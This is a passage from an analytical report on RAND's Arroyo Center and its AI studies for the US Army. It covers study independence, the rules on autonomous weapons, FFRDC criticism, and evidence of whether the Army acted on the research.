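RAND's largest defense AI study from this period assessed how ready the Defense Department was to use AI. Congress ordered the assessment in the 2019 defense authorization act, and the director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) also requested it. For the resulting report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020), a team from RAND's National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) interviewed experts in government, universities and industry, reviewed the department's AI investments, and studied historical cases.

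The team found the department badly placed in all six areas it assessed: organization, research and testing, adoption, innovation, data, and talent. The department's AI strategy had no baselines or measures of progress, its data were often missing or unusable, and it had no clear way to develop and keep skilled people. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) add in their summary of the assessment, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, that the JAIC lacked the authority, resources and visibility to spread AI across the department.

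The JAIC requested the study, which found that the JAIC needed more power. That finding may well be right, and the team also had Congress as a client. But the finding about power deserves more scrutiny than the one about bad data, which did not particularly benefit the JAIC.

Tarraf and colleagues also estimated that investments made in 2019 would take up to five years to produce widely used AI for office systems, five to ten years for most systems that support missions, such as software that analyzes drone video, and more than ten years for most AI in weapons and combat. The contracting pilot belongs in the quickest group, which fits the advice to start it at once. Automated convoys are closer to the slowest group because they face enemies and rough terrain, but McKay's team found that the Army could use them sooner by keeping a driver in each truck.

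In a study for the Department of the Air Force, *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) examined how the department turns information from many sources into an understanding of events, especially to find and track targets. They mainly advised starting with tools that fit the way analysts already work and preparing for more disruptive ones later. They recommended carefully built datasets and saw a continuing role for expert systems, an older kind of AI that follows rules written by people. They also wanted analysts to learn what a system's training data left out, so that they could predict its mistakes, and to keep practicing skills they might otherwise lose by relying on the software.

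These two recommendations also apply to Army analysts preparing for a battle. An analyst who knows that a model was trained only on Soviet-style opponents can distrust it when the enemy is organized differently, as long as they can still do the work without it.

RAND's researchers move between these projects. Justin Grana worked on both NDRI's assessment and the Army contracting study, and Kristin Warren worked on NDRI's assessment before leading the Air Force study. The differences between the studies are therefore probably due more to what the clients wanted than to different schools of thought inside RAND. Congress wanted to know whether a whole department was ready, so RAND gave it findings about authority and strategy. For Army Materiel Command, which wanted savings from its contracts, RAND produced a model for finding unspent money.

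NDRI's team avoided recommending particular technologies or comparing the United States with other countries because its mandate covered neither. Its research therefore does not cover whether China is ahead.

### Ethics and the rules on autonomous weapons

Forrest Morgan, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues examined the ethics of military AI in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a report from Project AIR FORCE, RAND's center for the Department of the Air Force. They expected armed forces to keep adding AI to their systems and thought an international ban was unlikely in the near term. They grouped the risks as ethical, such as machines killing without enough human control; operational, such as unreliable software; and strategic, such as faster escalation toward war. Their survey of Americans found general support for investing in military AI, but views of autonomous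 weapons depended on circumstances such as self-defense and whether the enemy used them.

Among other things, the study recommended explaining to the public how the military meant to limit the ethical risks. That advice is useful to an Air Force that has already decided to use AI. Someone who doubts that it should build AI weapons might have started by asking whether to build them.

The Arroyo Center's convoy and contracting studies barely touch on these issues, since supply trucks and contract databases don't decide whom to attack. The convoy study does raise a moral question about how much danger soldiers should face while the technology matures, but McKay's team treated it mainly as a matter of numbers and readiness.

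The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The armed robots in the Army's experimental platoon did not meet this definition if a soldier chose each target and fired the gun.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding when and where to switch a weapon on rather than approving every shot. Senior officials must generally approve a new autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before its use in the field. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against attacks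 too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

Senior officers sometimes promise more human control than the 2023 directive requires, though their statements do not change the directive. In March 2026, for example, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decisions about "what to shoot and what not to shoot", according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

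A human decision can become a formality when AI does most of the work leading up to it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using an AI system called Maven Smart System, did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If those 20 have to approve targets at close to the old rate, each will have little time to question the software's output, and automation bias, the tendency to trust such output too readily, will matter as much as the wording of the rules.

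The directive also requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before use. In 2019, NDRI's team concluded that existing tests could not ensure that AI would perform safely, especially in systems where a failure could kill people. They recommended that every AI project the department funded include money for testing.

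## How to judge whether a study was independent and whether the Army acted on it

Independence and influence need separate tests because a sponsor can ignore an independent study or act on a biased one that supports what it already wanted to do.

### Who shaped the study

A reader can judge a study's independence by asking who framed the question, who controlled the data, who reviewed the text and what remains unpublished. The Arroyo Center's contracting study is a useful example because its authors published enough for outsiders to check part of it.

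The four questions work better on single findings than on a whole study. This study's $1 billion estimate does badly on almost every question, because it suited a sponsor that wanted savings, outsiders can't get the data, and the calculation is unpublished. The study's criticism of the contracting command's security rules is more credible, because it was unflattering to the client, whose own staff could easily have contradicted it if it were wrong.

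The convoy study is harder to judge without knowing its sponsor or the makeup of its convoy. But the Army was already preparing to test trucks without drivers when McKay's team recommended keeping a driver in every truck, so they don't seem to have written what the Army hoped to hear.

The sponsor checks a draft's facts and classification, and RAND sends the draft to reviewers who did not work on the project. RAND doesn't normally publish the reviewers' comments, so readers can't see what they objected to. Peer review is a real but limited safeguard. For example, the contracting report's reviewers missed its mistaken claim about equipment purchases.

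### The case against FFRDCs, and the replies

Most published criticism is about FFRDCs in general, and much of it is about the Department of Energy's laboratories. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo, 2026), reviews the arguments and mentions the Arroyo Center only in a table of all 41 centers.

Federal law lets agencies award FFRDC contracts without competition. In 1997 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found this unjustified for much of the FFRDCs' work and bad for the Defense Department in the long run. That criticism is broad enough to apply to the Arroyo Center. In 2012 the Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, argued that private firms were at least as good as FFRDCs at systems engineering. The council's members stood to gain that work, and its argument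 has little bearing on the Arroyo Center, which does policy studies instead.

Defenders reply that some work needs access that the government shouldn't give to a company. *DOD's Use of Study and Analysis Centers* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an Army example. The Army chose the Arroyo Center for a 2016 study of long-term budget trends because the work required knowledge of defense planning scenarios, which would have given a contractor an advantage over its rivals. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders, took a middle position in 2016. It thought companies could provide most of the technical services that once only FFRDCs offered, but that confidentiality, conflicts of interest and long experience were often good reasons to use an FFRDC.

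Gallo notes that the Department of Energy began opening its laboratory contracts to other bidders and reported in 2009 that most of the new contractors had performed no better than the old ones. The comparison with the Arroyo Center is imperfect. A rival to the center would mainly need to hire analysts, so changing contractors might be less disruptive than at a laboratory.

The Arroyo Center also depends on a single customer, the Army, so a researcher who wants another project has a reason to please it. RAND as a whole depends less on the Army. In fiscal 2024 the center spent $37.7 million in federal research money, about 16 percent of the $234.6 million that RAND's four FFRDCs spent together. RAND is a nonprofit with no shareholders, but it still needs money to pay its researchers.

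Heavy demand may leave the Arroyo Center freer to disappoint a sponsor. Congress limits how many staff-years the Defense Department can buy from its FFRDCs, and officials told GAO in 2018 that the department wanted far more than the limit allowed. A center with more requests than it can accept depends less on any one sponsor. If the 2026 cut to the center's central budget has made it rely on individual commands to buy studies, it probably has less of this freedom now.

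The rules on conflicts of interest mostly deal with researchers' financial and family ties. GAO found in 2019 that RAND checked for these ties at the start of each project. One researcher who inherited stock during a project sold it, and RAND took another off a project because a spouse worked commercially in the same area. These checks make a researcher less likely to favor a truck manufacturer, but they don't address a researcher's wish to please the Army. The ban on competing with private firms covers the FFRDC but not its parent organization.

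Approval by the Arroyo Center Policy Committee gives some protection against a general who wants a study to support a pet project, because other senior leaders have to agree that the question matters. It gives much less protection when the whole Army leadership would rather avoid a question.

The last complaint is that some reports are restricted. RAND can't publish everything in a study that uses classified plans or a supplier's confidential costs, and without such material the center would have little advantage over a university. Outsiders must therefore trust people who have seen the full version, and even some of the Pentagon's own overseers see less than they would like. GAO's *Revising DOD Oversight Policy Could Assure Access to Performance and Effectiveness Information* (2022) found that the office in charge of the department's FFRDC program had no guaranteed annual access to information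 on how well the centers performed. The office had also met resistance when it asked for other information, such as spending on individual projects. The department agreed to fix the gap in its next policy update. In May 2026 Gallo still listed the fix as something Congress could order, so the department had probably not made it.

Privileged access may also matter less in practice than the rules suggest. By September 2019, 33 FFRDC projects had enrolled in a Defense Department pilot program on data access, and GAO counted only one from the Arroyo Center. Perhaps the center's researchers could already get most of what they needed from the Army.

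### Four grades of evidence for influence

The weakest evidence that a study had an effect is the center's own forecast. Six project summaries in RAND's 2021 annual report end with a statement of "expected impact", but none gives a measured result. The contracting study, for example, was expected to help the Army analyze all the data in its contracting system and find savings.

A citation in an Army document is better evidence, because it shows that somebody in the Army knew of the study. It doesn't show that the study changed anyone's mind, since officials also cite studies to defend decisions they have already made.

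The next kind of evidence is an Army decision that matches a study's recommendation. A match is stronger evidence of the study's influence when the recommendation was unusual. If a study advises the Army to test robots before buying them, and the Army does so, the study probably made no difference.

The annual report gives a stronger example from outside AI. The center compared eight ways of measuring how well American units work with allied ones and found that none had everything the Army needed. The Army then decided to build a new system. RAND says its finding led to that decision, which is plausible, but RAND has an interest in saying so.

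The best of the four is a decision that officials credit to the study. An Army official told GAO that the Army had used a tool from a 2013 Arroyo Center study to make decisions about recruiting, on which it spent nearly $1 billion a year. The Army estimated that the tool could save as much as hundreds of millions of dollars annually. That estimate comes from the organization that paid for the study, but an auditor could check the account because it specifies a tool, a user and a purpose.

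Evidence that the Army acted on a study is scarce, partly because the Army wasn't collecting it. In 2019 GAO found that neither the Defense Department nor the main sponsors of its five study centers tracked whether anyone carried out the centers' recommendations. Army officials said they were considering doing so. RAND's Air Force center had started tracking its own recommendations in 2015.

The Army asked sponsors whether projects had been worth the effort, and for fiscal 2010 to 2013 their answers were overwhelmingly positive. Its 2014 review of the center also highlighted 53 of the 114 projects completed in those years. This evidence shows that sponsors were satisfied and could point to useful work, but not how often they took the advice. Some defense officials objected that a study can be valuable without making recommendations, for example by explaining a problem. That's true, but it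 isn't a reason to ignore the recommendations a study does make.

### What the Army did afterwards

No Army official appears to have publicly credited the center with any of the following decisions.

| Army decision | Position in late 2026 | Evidence of a link to the center |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving convoy trucks | Army has turned to commercial driving systems | Partial match with the convoy study |
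| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Program halted in 2025; Army is developing other ground robots | None found |
| Human-machine units | Trials continue | Shared subject, but the trials began first |
| 49B AI career field | Open to officers | None found; work by another RAND center is closer |
| Merger of Army Futures Command | New command in place | None found |
| Project ARIA | First three teams at work | None found; technology companies are the partners |

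The convoy trucks are the most likely case of the Army acting on a study, but the link is weak. In September 2020, seven months after RAND announced the study, the Army fielded 60 sets of leader-follower equipment for testing, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground*. The plan was for one crewed vehicle to lead four unmanned trucks, and eventually nine. McKay's team thought the Army should postpone this kind of partially unmanned convoy. The Army has moved in stages, as the team advised, but it was already doing so before the study came out.

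The same article, an opinion piece, shows how outsiders can use a study. It cites the convoy research to argue that the Army should move money from robotic combat vehicles to supply trucks. For fiscal 2022, Congress had authorized $75 million to develop the Robotic Combat Vehicle, a scout for armored units, and $7.6 million to test leader-follower trucks. The article also repeats RAND's finding that keeping one driver per truck would make soldiers 38 percent more productive. This is probably not a separate benefit, because if 72 soldiers can do the work of 100, each does about 38 percent more.

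The Army halted the Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025 but kept the idea of sending machines ahead of soldiers, for example in its prototypes for breaching minefields. An article that cites a RAND study to argue against a program is not evidence that the study helped end the program.

The Army formed its experimental human-machine platoon in September 2023, almost two years before RAND published *One Team, One Fight*. Sponsors hear findings before publication, so the research might have affected later trials, but it is unlikely to have prompted the Army to form the platoon.

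In December 2025, the Army launched the 49B career field to train officers as specialists in AI and machine learning. The contracting study had recommended better tools, not a new career field. The closest RAND finding, about developing and keeping skilled people, came from the National Defense Research Institute and concerned the whole Defense Department.

In 2025 the Army merged Army Futures Command with its training and doctrine command to form Transformation and Training Command. There is no sign that the center recommended the merger, but it makes the center's influence harder to trace. Under the regulation, the Army relies on a project's sponsor to evaluate the project, and a reorganization can move or abolish the sponsor's office before anyone acts on the results.

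Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of AI) grew out of an exercise that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll held with AI experts in September 2025. According to Song (2026), in *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*, Deputy Under Secretary of the Army David Fitzgerald leads the project and by January 2026 was asking for new problems to work on.

The Army formally announced the project that March in *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026). One team is building AI agents to help with budgeting. Another is building a "model armory" where soldiers can get AI models that work without a reliable connection. A third wants to predict when equipment will need maintenance, starting at Anniston Army Depot, so that parts arrive before something breaks. The Army promises results in months, but the announcement doesn't report any.

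ARIA's emphasis on quick, practical projects resembles the contracting study's advice not to wait for a complete system. Many software companies give the same advice, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the Army acted on the study. The announcement names technology companies as partners but does not mention RAND. The Army's leaders almost certainly knew of the center, since the post of Under Secretary, held by Fitzgerald's superior, has included co-chairing its Policy Committee.

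GovCIO Media's *Project ARIA Pushes AI From Concept to Soldier-Ready Capability* reports that academic experts also take part in the project and that the Army wants their outside view. Companies know far more than RAND about building AI products, but a company that helps the Army decide what it needs may later sell it the product, a conflict of interest that the FFRDC rules exist to prevent. The Arroyo Center would be better suited to testing whether ARIA's tools work than to building them.

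### Which delays better analysis could have removed

If the Army already knows what is wrong, a study can't make it move faster. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) groups the obstacles to AI adoption under eight headings: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as the main example and draws on interviews and personal experience, so the paper is better evidence about aviation than about office software.

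Its most revealing case is the Army's attempt, which began in 2014, to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Helicopter crews were also too busy to deal with its technical problems, and some units deployed without their Shadows. Yet the Army kept the program until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

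The soldiers who flew these missions knew about the problems, but they had no good way to tell senior leaders, and the Army rewarded officers who reported success. Researchers from outside the chain of command could have interviewed the crews, compared missions with and without the drone, and given the Army a reason to stop years earlier. But if the aviation branch had sponsored the study, it might well have asked how to make the pairing work better rather than whether to end it. Steckler proposes letting soldiers report failing systems anonymously, which would avoid this problem and probably cost less than a study.

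Analysis might also have helped Replicator, a Pentagon program that promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Comparing drones on price and resistance to jamming could have improved the choice, and studying how units would use them could have given those units the guidance they never got. Analysis would not have removed the contracting rules and divided responsibilities that two program officials blamed for the results.

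Analysis can do little about industrial delays beyond giving early warning. American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and other parts, and factories take years to build. Other delays, such as those for testing, are worth keeping. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent, which may get equipment to soldiers sooner but leaves them to discover more of its faults. Steckler wants the Pentagon to expand testing instead.

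The center could probably help most with staffing. Steckler expects the AI career field's graduate-level requirements to produce too few officers. He also notes that the Army won't assign its new robotics technicians below brigade level, which keeps them out of the smaller units that use the machines. Analysts can use personnel data and field trials to determine how many specialists the Army needs and where it should put them. Army officials told GAO in 2019 that manpower policy was among the subjects the center's researchers knew best.
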